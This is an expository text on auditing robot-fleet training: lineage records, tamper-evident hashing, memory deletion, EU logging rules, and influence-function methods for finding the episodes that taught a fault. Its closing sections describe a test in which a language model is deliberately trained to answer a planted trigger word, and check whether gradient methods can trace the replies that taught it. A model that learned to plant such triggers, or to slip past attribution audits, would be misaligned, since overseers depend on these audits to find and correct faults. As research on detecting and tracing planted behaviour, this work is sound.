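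In a trial with two robots, the first copy of a triangle scored 0.47 for similarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The copying robot had added two short segments, which made the path look like a figure of eight. The other robot copied this mistake almost perfectly, scoring 0.94. Every later copy descended from that first bad copy, and figures of eight came to dominate the trial.

The family tree shows where the error entered but not why. Winfield and Erbas suggest that the light may have changed, that triangles may be hard for these robots to copy, or that the software may have estimated the turns incorrectly. Similarly, a fleet's records might lead an auditor to robot 17's episode but contain nothing about its force sensor.

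Similarity scores are also a poor substitute for recorded links. One pattern scored only 0.55 against its parent, mainly because it had lost a short first segment. Ignoring that segment raised the score to 0.91.

### What a fleet would need to record

Each e-puck pattern had one parent, but a version of a fleet's policy can have thousands. The table lists what a company would need to save to trace a flaw through those parents.

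| Record | What to save | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Serial number and every worker identity it has used | Match an episode to a physical machine |
| Sensor calibration | Date of each check and the error found before any adjustment | Find the episodes that a drifting sensor could have affected |
| Software and policy | The versions running during the episode | Tell an original flaw from a copied one |
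| Operator and label | A code for the operator, the label and the version of the labelling rule | Find everything approved under a rule that ignored force |
| Dataset snapshot | A fixed list of the episodes available to a training run | See what a rolling buffer contained at the time |
| Sampling weights | The chance of drawing each example, or the events that changed it | See how much an episode counted |
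| Training run | Code, settings, random seed, starting policy and resulting policy | Repeat the run without one source |
| Recipients | Every robot or server that loaded the policy, and when | List the robots that may have the flaw |

The 96-robot fleet already attaches some of this to its data, including the worker identity and the policy version. Calibration records are easier to overlook. When the technician replaced robot 17's force sensor, the old sensor was the best evidence of what had gone wrong. Testing it with a known force of 25 newtons before the replacement would have shown a reading of 10 newtons. The date of its last correct reading would then have limited the search to episodes recorded since.

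With these records, robot 17's lineage graph might contain the following links:

1. Robot 17 records episode 5012 while running policy version 180. A technician last checked its force sensor on 2 March.
2. Operator 9 marks the episode a success under labelling rule 4.
3. Dataset snapshot 31 includes episode 5012 and 2,399 others.
4. Training run 52 starts from version 180, learns from snapshot 31 and produces version 181.
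5. The cloud servers switch to version 181 at 14:05, and 95 robots begin using it. Robot 40 is in the repair shop.
6. Robot 60 records episode 5900 while running version 181, and snapshot 32 includes that episode.

An auditor who notices the hard grip in episode 5900 can follow the links back through version 181 and run 52 to snapshot 31. An auditor who starts from the faulty sensor can follow them forward to every episode recorded with it, every policy trained on those episodes and every robot that used one of those policies.

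The World Wide Web Consortium published a general standard for graphs like this, PROV-DM, in 2013. It describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. Here the entities would include episodes and policies, the activities would include labelling and training, and the agents would be whoever was responsible, such as operator 9.

A link in such a graph does not mean that one item justified another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records kept by software agents, distinguishes causing an action from justifying it, since a false memory can cause an action without being evidence that the action was right. The graph for robot 17 doesn't even establish a cause. It shows only that run 52 could have learned the grip from episode 5012 or from any of the other 2,399 episodes.

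A program can follow the links quickly, at least for stored text. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of MemClaw, a memory service for groups of software agents that stores each entry's writer, source and derivation. The service reconstructed all 50 test chains, each four steps long, with the correct writers, and took less than a second per step. The team tested its own service on chains made for the purpose, so the result shows that the links work when the software saves them, but not how often other software would fail to save one.

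The same tests revealed a problem that a fleet could easily have too. MemClaw filters out near-duplicates before a second program checks for contradictions, so the filter can reject a correction before it is checked. In a robot memory, "grip phones at 10 newtons" might look like a duplicate of "grip phones at 25 newtons". The log should therefore include rejected entries, or an auditor might conclude that no robot ever disagreed.

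### What hashes and signatures prove

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the records, which a *hash* can reveal. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

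A robot could calculate the hash of each episode as soon as it ends and *sign* the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with the robot's key and that the episode has not changed since. If someone later edited a reading in robot 17's log from 25 newtons to 10, the check would fail.

Signing each episode separately doesn't reveal that one is missing. Deletions become visible if each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, because removing entry 500 would then break the link from entry 501. A company that controls the whole log and the keys could still rebuild the log from that point, so it would need to regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an insurer.

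These checks detect tampering, but they don't establish that a record is true. Robot 17's faulty sensor reports 10 newtons when the real force is 25, and the robot signs the wrong number. The operator's success label can also be wrong and still have a valid signature. Both records would pass every check because nobody tampered with them. To discover the sensor error, someone has to compare the reading with independent evidence, such as a calibration test.

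If a program converts a file, for example by compressing an episode's video, the new file no longer matches the original hash. The program should record both hashes and its own version, so that an auditor can tell an authorised conversion from tampering. Such protection seems uncommon so far. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering, although they did not try to cover the whole field.

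### Listing everything the writer saw

A hash can protect a list of sources, but someone has to decide what belongs on the list. If a language model reads 50 notes and writes one packing rule, nobody can see directly which notes it used. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, avoid guessing by recording every input to the model as a parent of its output. Their *sound rule* covers new messages, any recent conversation shown to the model and every stored memory the software retrieved for it.

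If neither robot 17's note nor anything derived from it was in the model's input, the note cannot have affected the new rule. The same information could still have affected the rule if the model had learned it in its own training or another robot had supplied it independently.

Ameur and colleagues added the rule to mem0, an open-source memory system for software agents, with about 140 lines of code. The code saves each incoming message as a source and starts a list. Whenever mem0 retrieves a memory for the model, the code adds it to the list. When the model then writes a memory, the code records everything on the list as its parents. In their main test, the complete system added about 0.11 milliseconds per stored item, which is negligible next to the time the model takes to write.

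Linera, a system designed to make deleted information unreadable, encrypts each memory with a key calculated partly from its parents' keys. Destroying a source's key therefore also locks everything derived from it. The encryption also protects the lineage, because the system can no longer decrypt an entry if someone replaces one of its listed parents with another.

To test it, the researchers hid 35 secrets, such as door codes, in 128 conversation sessions. A language model wrote 967 memories from the sessions without knowing which messages mattered. The researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets and acted as an attacker with access to every file and the current keys. They recovered information about 22 of the secrets from the model's memories when they had destroyed only the deleted messages' keys, and about none when they had followed the sound rule.

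The sound rule listed so many descendants that it deleted 526 items, including the 35 original messages and about half of the memories the model had written. A narrower rule, which recorded only the three inputs most similar to each new memory, deleted just 56 items but left traces of three secrets. With a larger model and more conversations, the narrower rule missed 13 of 71.

If a fraction *p* of all sources is suspect and an entry descends from *f* sources, the chance that it has at least one suspect ancestor is about

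1 − (1 − *p*)ᶠ

If 1% of a fleet's episodes are suspect, a packing rule based on 100 episodes has a 63% chance of drawing on at least one suspect episode, while a rule based on four has a 4% chance. The measured results were similar. With the larger model, forgetting 1% of messages deleted 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time and read no earlier summaries.

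The agent answered questions somewhat better with memories made in small groups, scoring 31.8 out of 100 against 27.8. A fleet could also merge a few episodes at a time, but the benefit would disappear if it kept merging the results. In an artificial test with 100,000 stored items, a typical message had nine descendants when the software used only original messages and 13,023 when it also built on earlier summaries.

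Default settings can make the problem much worse. In one test, mem0 by default gave the model the last ten messages each time, so every message soon became a parent of nearly everything that followed. As a result, forgetting two of the six messages left only one of 11 memories.

The sound rule excludes very little when applied to a policy's weights. Version 181's parents are 2,400 episodes and version 180, which has thousands of ancestors of its own. After enough updates, almost every episode the fleet ever trained on is an ancestor of the current policy. The list of ancestors still rules out episodes that a robot recorded later or that no training run used.

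The rule also depends on software that detects every input. Ameur and colleagues warn that a tool could read the memory without going through their code. Robots can also bypass the software by learning from watching each other. The e-pucks never exchanged a file, so a log of only their messages would have shown no link between them.

### Estimating which sources mattered

When the list of parents is complete but long, an estimate can help decide which to inspect first. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such estimates for text written by software agents. The system runs alongside the agent and doesn't need access to the model's internals.

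For each sentence the agent writes, the program finds the passage closest in meaning in each input document and attributes the sentence to the document with the best match. It uses the similarity score as the confidence and assigns the rest to the model's own knowledge. For example, it might attribute a sentence 72% to the user's request and 28% to the model.

Hou and colleagues tested the program on answers from three language models to ten questions in Chinese. It had to decide whether each sentence came mainly from the user, a web page or the model itself, and was right 66–79% of the time, depending on the model. When the team combined the questions into longer sessions, accuracy fell to 55–63%. The test was small, with 63 to 70 sentences per model, and another language model helped produce the correct labels.

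When the program named one of the three sources, its confidence score differed from its actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average, so a score of 72% does not mean a 72% chance of being right.

A simpler approach was to compare each sentence with every sentence in every document. It took at least 17 times as long and was right for only 41–57% of sentences. A web page with thousands of sentences often contains one that looks similar by chance, while a user's short request has few chances to match. Searching a fleet's notes this way could wrongly trace a flaw to whichever robot had written the most. Numbers are a further difficulty for robots, because most such comparisons rate "grip at 10 newtons" and "grip at 25 newtons" as close in meaning.

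A fleet could record how each training example affected the policy weights. Each example produces a *gradient*, which describes how to adjust the weights to fit that example better. Training software normally discards gradients after using them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) instead compresses each gradient and saves it with a link to the source file, so an auditor can query it later without going through the training data again.

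The extra time was modest in tests on language models. Saving the gradients and the statistics needed to interpret them added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a model with a billion weights, and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The best configuration of a competing tool, LogIX, added 10.7% and 27.0%. In the lightest version of Traceprop, which covers only the last part of the model, each record took about 2 kilobytes, so a training run that drew a million examples would need about 2 gigabytes.

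It is less clear whether the saved gradients would find a corrupted trace. Nautiyal planted examples with wrong labels and ranked every example by how suspicious its gradient looked. A wrongly labelled example ranked above a correct one 78–79% of the time. Ranking by gradient size alone did just as well, so saving the full gradient gave no advantage. In a second test, with planted triggers, comparing the model's internal representations of the examples worked better than any method based on gradients.

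Neither LMLineage nor Traceprop has results on robots. Robot policies have gradients too, so the logging could carry over, but a robot's training examples are often nearly identical from one moment to the next, which could make individual gradients harder to tell apart. Whichever estimate it used, a fleet would still need the complete list of parents, because an estimate can rank only the sources on that list.

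### How much storage it takes

Most of the cost of keeping lineage comes from the recordings. A typical phone packaging episode in *Learning from Fleet Experience* takes up 1.58 GB, and each robot finishes one about every four minutes. For 96 robots, that comes to

96 × 15 × 1.58 GB ≈ 2,275 GB

or about 2.3 terabytes an hour. The fleet already sends this much to the cloud for training, using about a sixth of its 30-gigabit connection. The extra cost lies in keeping it afterwards.

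Nearly all of that space holds uncompressed images. The three camera pictures take up 0.45 MB at each step, or 1.58 GB over an episode of about 3,500 steps. The robot's 16 measurements and 16 action values need only 128 bytes per step, or less than half a megabyte per episode, if each value takes 4 bytes.

Yammine and colleagues project far less, 3.9 terabytes a month for 100 warehouse robots, because those robots store only short compressed clips. The table compares the options for eight-hour days.

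| What the company keeps | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full recordings, 96 robots | 18.2 TB | 546 TB |
| The same recordings at one twentieth of the size | 0.9 TB | 27 TB |
| Measurements and actions without images, 96 robots | 5.2 GB | 155 GB |
| A 2 KB lineage entry, hash and signature per episode, 96 robots | 24 MB | 0.7 GB |
| Compact warehouse memories, 100 robots | 131 GB | 3.9 TB |

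The second row uses the compression that the warehouse system achieves on its video clips. Nobody has tested whether a packing policy trained on images compressed that much would work as well.

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 30 days of full recordings would cost about $10,900 a month, and keeping a year of them would cost about $131,000 a month. The lineage entries for the same 30 days would cost between one and two cents a month. The company therefore has little financial reason to delete the lineage, even if it deletes the recordings.

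Keeping the measurements would also take little storage. Adding a force reading for each gripper would take about 28 kilobytes per episode. Comparing robot 17's gripper commands and force readings with those of other robots could expose its faulty sensor. The images would be much less help in finding the fault.

The policy learns from the images, though, so nobody can run a leave-one-out test on robot 17's episodes once the images are deleted. As a compromise, a company could keep full recordings for a few months and then save only a sample, along with every episode recorded shortly before a sensor failed a check. This would work only if the company checked sensors more often than it deleted recordings.

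A saved policy with 3 billion weights needs about 6 GB at two bytes per weight, so 100 old versions would take 600 GB, about as much as the full recordings use in 16 minutes. Records of the sampling weights need even less space. In the 96-robot system, a list of the segments retrieved for a failure would take up a few hundred bytes, and an auditor could recalculate the sampling weights from these lists. The company would also have to log when episodes entered and left the buffer, and which examples the training program actually drew.

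### What existing rules require

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state so investigators could work out why an accident happened. A black box in robot 60 could show that the robot gripped a phone too hard and which policy it was using, but not that the policy had learned the grip from robot 17.

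The European Union has binding rules on logging for some machines. Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, says that the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period. As adopted in 2023, the regulation contains two logging duties that matter here:

- Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year.
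- Machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software. This log must remain available for five years after each upload.

Both duties are meant to let a manufacturer show the authorities that a machine meets the rules, and both concern safety, so a policy that damages phones would probably fall outside them. If a learned model also decided when a robot should stop for a person, the five-year log could show which version was in use, but the regulation does not require a list of the episodes that trained it.

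Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. Nautiyal presents Traceprop's reports as a way to meet the duties in Article 26, which covers organisations that use high-risk systems. This reading is generous, because Article 26 refers to logs the system generates during operation, not a record of how each training example affected it.

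The Act's rules on technical documentation come closer to covering training lineage. They require the developer of a high-risk system to describe the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected and labelled. For the phone-packing fleet, a general description of the robots, dates and labelling rules might be enough. The rules don't clearly require a record linking an episode to a policy version, or that version to the robots that received it.

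The EU also changed the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the changes also took machinery and its AI safety components out of the part of the Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

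Ståhl and Romani illustrate the risk with an imagined forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. In their example, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The logs the Machinery Regulation requires might help an investigator check the sensors, but checking the training data would depend on whatever records the manufacturer had chosen to keep.

### How privacy limits what a company can keep

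Robot recordings can include personal data. Warehouse cameras film workers, and each success label shows what an operator was doing at a particular time. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs it for a stated purpose, and people can ask for their data to be erased in certain circumstances. A possible future audit is therefore a weak reason to keep every recording forever.

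Some of the conflict is easy to avoid. A lineage entry can identify the operator by a code, with the matching names in a separate file that few people can open. The code is still personal data while that file exists, but an auditor can use it to check whether one person approved all the bad episodes without learning who that person is. Yammine and colleagues reuse their image-processing models to detect people and blank them out of the picture. This would remove little that an investigation of grip force needs, but if a worker had been handing phones to robot 17 at an odd angle, the blanked area would hide the cause.

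A company can also erase a recording and keep its place in the graph. In Linera, the links between memories stay readable after the contents become unreadable. An auditor could see that a deleted episode had been a parent of version 181, but not what happened in it. The remaining links reduce privacy, because they reveal that the recording existed, when the robot made it and how many later items used it.

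Ordinary deletion may not remove a memory's contents. Ameur and colleagues asked mem0 to delete its memories about two messages containing three secrets. It removed three memories, and none of the rest mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the system's files, partly because mem0 saves the text of every deleted memory in a history log.

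## Can a fault be traced to the training examples that taught it?

With complete records, an auditor could narrow the search for the hard grip to the 2,400 episodes in one dataset snapshot. Testing each episode by retraining without it would take 2,400 training runs. An *influence function* estimates the results of all those runs from a single trained policy. Robotics researchers have used influence functions to choose better training data, with good results on real robot arms. Finding the examples that taught a fault is harder, and a careful recent test on a language model mostly failed to do it.

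### How an influence function works

Training looks for the weights *θ* that make the average error on *n* examples as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*z*ᵢ; *θ*)

Here *z*ᵢ is one example and *ℓ* is the policy's error on it. The trained weights are *θ̂*. To see how much an example *z* matters, we increase its weight in the average by a tiny amount *ε* and work out what changes:

1. At *θ̂* the average error is at its lowest point, so its slope is zero. The extra weight adds a slope of *ε*∇*ℓ*(*z*; *θ̂*), where ∇ is the gradient.
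2. The policy's weights shift until the slope is zero again. The shift is about −*εH*⁻¹∇*ℓ*(*z*; *θ̂*), where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *L*. It describes how steeply the average error curves, and the weights move further where the curve is shallow.
3. Let *f* be a number that measures the behaviour, such as grip force. Multiplying the shift by ∇*f* gives the change in *f*.

Dividing that change by *ε* gives the influence of *z*:

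*Ψ*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ̂*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*; *θ̂*)

Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing one means setting *ε* to −1/*n*. The estimated change in behaviour is −*Ψ*(*z*)/*n*.

Suppose a policy has a single weight, its grip force, and its error on an episode is half the squared difference from the force recorded there. The recorded force is 10 newtons in 99 episodes and 25 in one episode from robot 17, so training sets the weight to the average, 10.15. Both ∇*f* and *H* equal 1, and the gradient for robot 17's episode is 10.15 − 25 = −14.85. The episode's influence is therefore 14.85. Removing it from the 100 episodes should lower the grip force by a hundredth of that, 0.1485, to 10.0015 newtons, which is close to the 10 newtons that retraining without it would give.

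With only three episodes, at 10, 10 and 25 newtons, the same method predicts that removing the 25-newton episode would lower the grip from 15 newtons to 11.7, but it would actually fall to 10. The formula is accurate for small changes, and removing a third of the data is a large change.

For a real policy, *H* may have no inverse, because a neural network has many equally good settings of its weights (Lee, Smith and colleagues, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, 2025). Programmers get round this by adding a small constant to *H*, which makes the result approximate. *H* is also far too big to store, with 9 × 10¹⁸ entries for a policy with 3 billion weights. Practical methods therefore work with gradients compressed to a few thousand numbers each.

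### From one action to a whole task

A robot's behaviour is harder to trace to its training examples than a single answer from an image classifier. A robot may take hundreds of actions before a book falls off a shelf, and nobody has recorded what the right action would have been at each step. A policy can also copy its training examples closely and still fail when a small mistake puts the robot in a situation unlike those in the examples.

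Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, deal with this by letting the trained policy attempt the task several times. Each attempt scores +1 for success or −1 for failure. The influence of a training demonstration is then

*Ψ*(*ξ*) ≈ (1/*m*) Σ (*R*(*τ*)/*T*) ΣΣ *Ψ*ₐ((*s*′, *a*′), (*s*, *a*))

The symbols are:

- *ξ* is the demonstration, made up of states *s* and actions *a*
- *τ* is one of the *m* attempts, made up of states *s*′ and actions *a*′
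- *R*(*τ*) is the attempt's score, +1 or −1
- *T* is the number of steps, which we take to be the same for every recording
- *Ψ*ₐ is the *action influence*, which estimates how much more likely the robot's action *a*′ would become if training gave more weight to the demonstrated action *a*

The first sum covers all the attempts, and the double sum covers every pairing of a step in the attempt with a step in the demonstration. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely.

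Action influence is the earlier formula with *f* set to the logarithm of the action's probability. The logarithm turns the probability of a whole attempt into a sum of terms, some describing the policy's choices and others describing how the world responded. The terms for the world's responses don't depend on the policy's weights, so they disappear from the gradient, which can then be computed without a physical model of how books fall.

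An auditor has to choose the scores carefully, because the phone fleet's labels would give +1 to an attempt with a hard grip, and robot 17's episode would then get credit for teaching that grip. The auditor would need to measure the grip with a separate instrument and give −1 to every attempt in which the robot squeezed too hard.

The policies in these experiments require a further approximation because they produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, which makes the action's probability hard to calculate. Agia and colleagues first used the training error instead, but the examples rated most influential rarely resembled what the robot had done. They then switched to another substitute, which earlier work on similar models had found to agree better with the results of retraining.

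### What CUPID found on real robots

In the most relevant experiment, a robot arm had to pull a particular book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, the arm could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the arm had to use a vertical motion to keep that book from falling. All 120 demonstrations were successful, but the researchers had built a misleading pattern into them:

- 60 showed a book on its own, a white background and a horizontal pull
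- 20 showed a stacked book, a white background and a vertical pull
- 40 showed a stacked book, a dark background and a vertical pull

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and it succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials (44%). CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers filtered the data by these scores and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance.

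A competing method, Demo-SCORE, learns to distinguish the scenes in successful attempts from those in failed ones. It seems to have relied on the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the background that led to the wrong movement. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would have made the problem worse. An auditor who looked only for training episodes that resembled the failures could make the same mistake.

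None of the low-scoring demonstrations contained an error. As with the phones on black and white tables, the fault came from the mixture of demonstrations. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate an episode, but it doesn't show that the episode is corrupted.

In a second experiment, the arm had to move a bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin, and in 40 it first picked the bin up and moved it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on demonstrations that CUPID had filtered or selected picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84–88% of trials. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successes to compare with the failures.

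Agia and colleagues also tested CUPID on three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each. Filtering the demonstrations improved performance on the hardest task, in which two arms work together. In the object-lifting task, the policy reached its best performance with about 15% of the demonstrations, so most were redundant. In the third task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. CUPID needed about 25–50 attempts to rank the demonstrations consistently in the two easier tasks and 50–100 in the hardest.

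The simulated data came with ratings of each demonstration's quality. Another method, DemInf, chose demonstrations with higher ratings than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's choices performed as well or better. Expert ratings may therefore be a poor guide to which episodes are harming a policy.

### Scaling up to larger fleets

CUPID's scores came from small policies, with about 24 million weights, and calculating them took about as much computing as training the policy. Three other methods work with larger datasets, larger models or simulated data.

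*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a *datamodel*, which predicts how well a policy would perform from a list of the data used to train it. Each group of examples has a score, and the prediction is the sum of the scores for the groups on the list. The direct way to find the scores is to train policies on many random subsets of the data and fit the scores to the results. If the datamodel predicted grip force, and policies trained with robot 17's episodes gripped 4 newtons harder on average than policies trained without them, the score for those episodes would be about 4.

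Random subsets can also help when several sources teach the same flaw. In the earlier toy model, any two of the five robots were enough to produce the flaw, so removing one changed nothing. If each robot instead has a 50% chance of being in each subset, the flaw appears in 15/16 of the policies trained with robot A and 11/16 of those trained without it, so robot A scores 1/4 instead of zero. Distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would probably take dozens of training runs.

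For larger models, Dass and colleagues differentiate through the whole training process to calculate how the result would change if each example counted for more or less. This still takes several times as much computation as training one policy. They also avoid extra robot trials by measuring the policy's error on a few demonstrations that they kept out of training. To trace a hard grip this way, an auditor could keep a few recordings of hard grips out of training and look for the training data that makes the policy better at predicting them.

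Dass and colleagues found that scores for single examples were often too noisy to use, so they grouped the examples into parts of recordings or whole recordings. On Open X-Embodiment, the large public collection, the data they selected gave the highest success rates in all four real-robot settings they tried. The recordings with the highest and lowest scores typically looked alike and often came from the same robot or dataset, so someone watching the videos might not be able to tell which ones were harmful.

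*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies CUPID's approach to π₀, the base model that the 96-robot fleet uses. It compresses the gradients layer by layer and replaces *H* with a much smaller approximation, which cut the computing time for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. A single ranking across all tasks would favour the tasks with the largest gradients, so ATHENA combines each demonstration's rank for its own task with its rank for the other tasks.

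The simulated robots did about as well with half the demonstrations as with all of them. On six real tasks, a policy trained on the two thirds of the data selected by ATHENA succeeded in 68.0% of trials, compared with 60.0% for the full data and 50.0% for a random two thirds. Each policy had 150 trials, so the gain over the full data is only 12 successes and could be due to chance. The larger gain over random selection is less likely to be.

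*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selects simulated demonstrations for training real robots. Adding up a demonstration's influence on successful attempts can hide which attempts it supports. For example, one demonstration might influence two attempts by 3 and 1, and another might influence them by 1 and 3. Both total 4, but each mainly supports a different attempt. TUCO therefore keeps the influence on each attempt as well as the total, and favours demonstrations that support attempts with little support from those already chosen.

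The researchers chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations for each of three real tasks and ran 40 trials per task. TUCO's choices gave an average success rate of 85.8%, compared with 73.3% for CUPID, 62.5% for DataMIL and 25.8% for both random selection and the full set. The methods evidently selected different data, since on one task, putting a peg in a hole, CUPID's choices led to 75.0% success and DataMIL's to 22.5%.

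| Method | What the score measures | Largest scale of scoring | Real-robot result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Effect on successful and failed attempts | About 24 million weights, 300 demonstrations per task | 44% to 84% on the bookshelf task |
| DataMIL | Effect on error for demonstrations kept out of training | 24 public datasets | Highest success in four settings |
| ATHENA | Effect on attempts at the same task and at other tasks | A billion-weight model, 2,500 demonstrations, 50 tasks | 60.0% to 68.0% across six tasks |
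| TUCO | Effect on attempts, and what each demonstration adds to the chosen set | 5,000 simulated demonstrations per task | 25.8% to 85.8% across three tasks |

### Why choosing data is easier than finding a culprit

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes CUPID as tracing a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that influenced them. The experiments mainly support a weaker claim, that policies improve when researchers use CUPID's scores to choose training data.

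Suppose one of 300 episodes is corrupted and a method ranks it as the 95th most harmful. Removing the 100 ranked worst would remove it and improve the policy. But an auditor who inspected episodes in that order would look at 94 uncorrupted ones first and might well stop before reaching the corrupted one. The policy could also improve because the method removed redundant or clumsy episodes and left the corrupted one in. Agia and colleagues note that choosing data only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer attempts than measuring each one's influence precisely.

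The bookshelf experiment came closest to testing whether a method can find a known cause, because the researchers had designed the misleading pattern. But the cause was a group that made up half the dataset, which is much easier to find than one episode among thousands.

The version of TUCO that Zhu and colleagues used on real robots is even less suited to tracing faults. They scored the simulated data against ten successful attempts per task and no failures. If those successes had included hard grips, TUCO would have favoured demonstrations that taught the robot to grip hard.

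### A test with a planted cause

To test whether a method can trace a fault to the training examples that taught it, someone has to plant examples that teach a known fault. Nautiyal did this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (October 2026), using a language model of 1.5 billion weights. Nautiyal, who also built the gradient-logging tool Traceprop, released the test as BehaviorTrace.

The planted behaviour was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The model first learned this response from a short round of ordinary training on ten examples. It then had 1,000 steps of *reinforcement learning*, in which it writes several replies to each prompt and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. During the first 200 steps, half of the replies were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The replies that received the bonus were the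 known causes of the behaviour.

In an earlier, closely matched setup where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal had already confirmed by retraining that such replies caused the behaviour. Removing the boosted replies reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds (seven, three and six of the 20 test prompts). Removing the same number of other replies, chosen at random, made no difference in any run. In the first run, the model still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time without the boosted replies, because the ten initial examples had also taught it.

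Nautiyal then tested whether gradients could be used to find the boosted replies without retraining. Several methods compared the gradient from each training step with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". As a control, Nautiyal ranked the steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour. In a second test, Nautiyal examined individual replies. The table shows both tests, with a separate column for each seed.

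| Test | Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find boosted replies by training step | Best gradient method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% | About 9% |
| Find boosted replies by training step | Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% | About 9% |
| Rank replies containing "QZXBT" above others | Gradient direction | 48.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 50% |
| Rank replies containing "QZXBT" above others | Gradient size alone | 72.6% | 52.4% | 73.7% | 50% |

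In the first test, the percentage is the share of top-ranked replies that were boosted, counting only as many top-ranked replies as there were boosted ones. The gradient methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the control, which ranked replies by gradient size alone, did better than they did on two of the three seeds.

This kind of reinforcement learning compares replies to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all earn the same reward. The bonus made some rewards higher than others, so steps with boosted replies tended to produce larger gradients. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning, regardless of what it learned there.

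Among the early steps that changed the model, every method scored within about 3 percentage points of chance. This was largely unavoidable because the software saved only one gradient for all 16 replies in a step, so no method could tell them apart. Tracing individual episodes in a fleet therefore requires saving a gradient for each one.

### Why the verdict kept changing

For the second test, Nautiyal calculated a separate gradient for every reply, using the model after 100 steps. The training logs held only hashes of the original replies, from which gradients can't be calculated, so Nautiyal had to generate new replies. The test therefore shows only whether gradients can pick out replies similar to those that taught the fault.

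By this point, between 82% and 93% of the model's replies contained "QZXBT". A reply without it was unusual, so ranking replies by the probability the model assigned them did at least as well as the gradient methods. For seed 2, ranking by probability alone was right 72.4% of the time, against 66.9% for the best method that used gradient direction. A fleet could run into the same problem. Once almost every robot grips hard, a method that only picks out typical episodes would seem good at finding hard grips.

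The second half of the table shows the results after Nautiyal corrected for this. Gradient direction was no better than chance for seed 0, but it beat both chance and gradient size for seed 1. For seed 2 it beat chance but not size. Nautiyal had decided in advance what would count as a clear success, and none of the three runs met that standard.

The test results varied even for the same model. When Nautiyal generated a fresh set of replies from the seed 1 model, the score for gradient direction fell from 62.4% to 52.6%, which was no longer clearly above chance. Someone who ran the test once could have concluded that the method worked or that it failed, depending on which replies the model wrote.

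Nautiyal isolated the part of the gradient that came from "QZXBT", rather than using the gradient for a whole reply, and compared it with a target made from places where the model had actually used the word. The two aligned for all three seeds, with scores of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, all clearly above zero on a scale where 0 means no alignment and 1 means perfect alignment. When Nautiyal made the target by putting the word at the start of an artificial reply, the scores were close to zero or negative.

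This suggests that an auditor of a robot fleet should focus on the moment when the fault occurs. A phone packaging episode has about 3,500 time steps, and the grip closes during only a small fraction of them, so averaging over the whole episode could hide the signal. The hard grip may still be more difficult to find than "QZXBT", a single distinctive string. Nobody has run this test on a robot policy, and the link between gradient size and the bonus depends on the type of reinforcement learning Nautiyal used. The 96-robot fleet learns by imitating successful episodes, so it might have a different confounding factor, such as how often the training program drew each episode.

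### Tracing a fault to a stage of training

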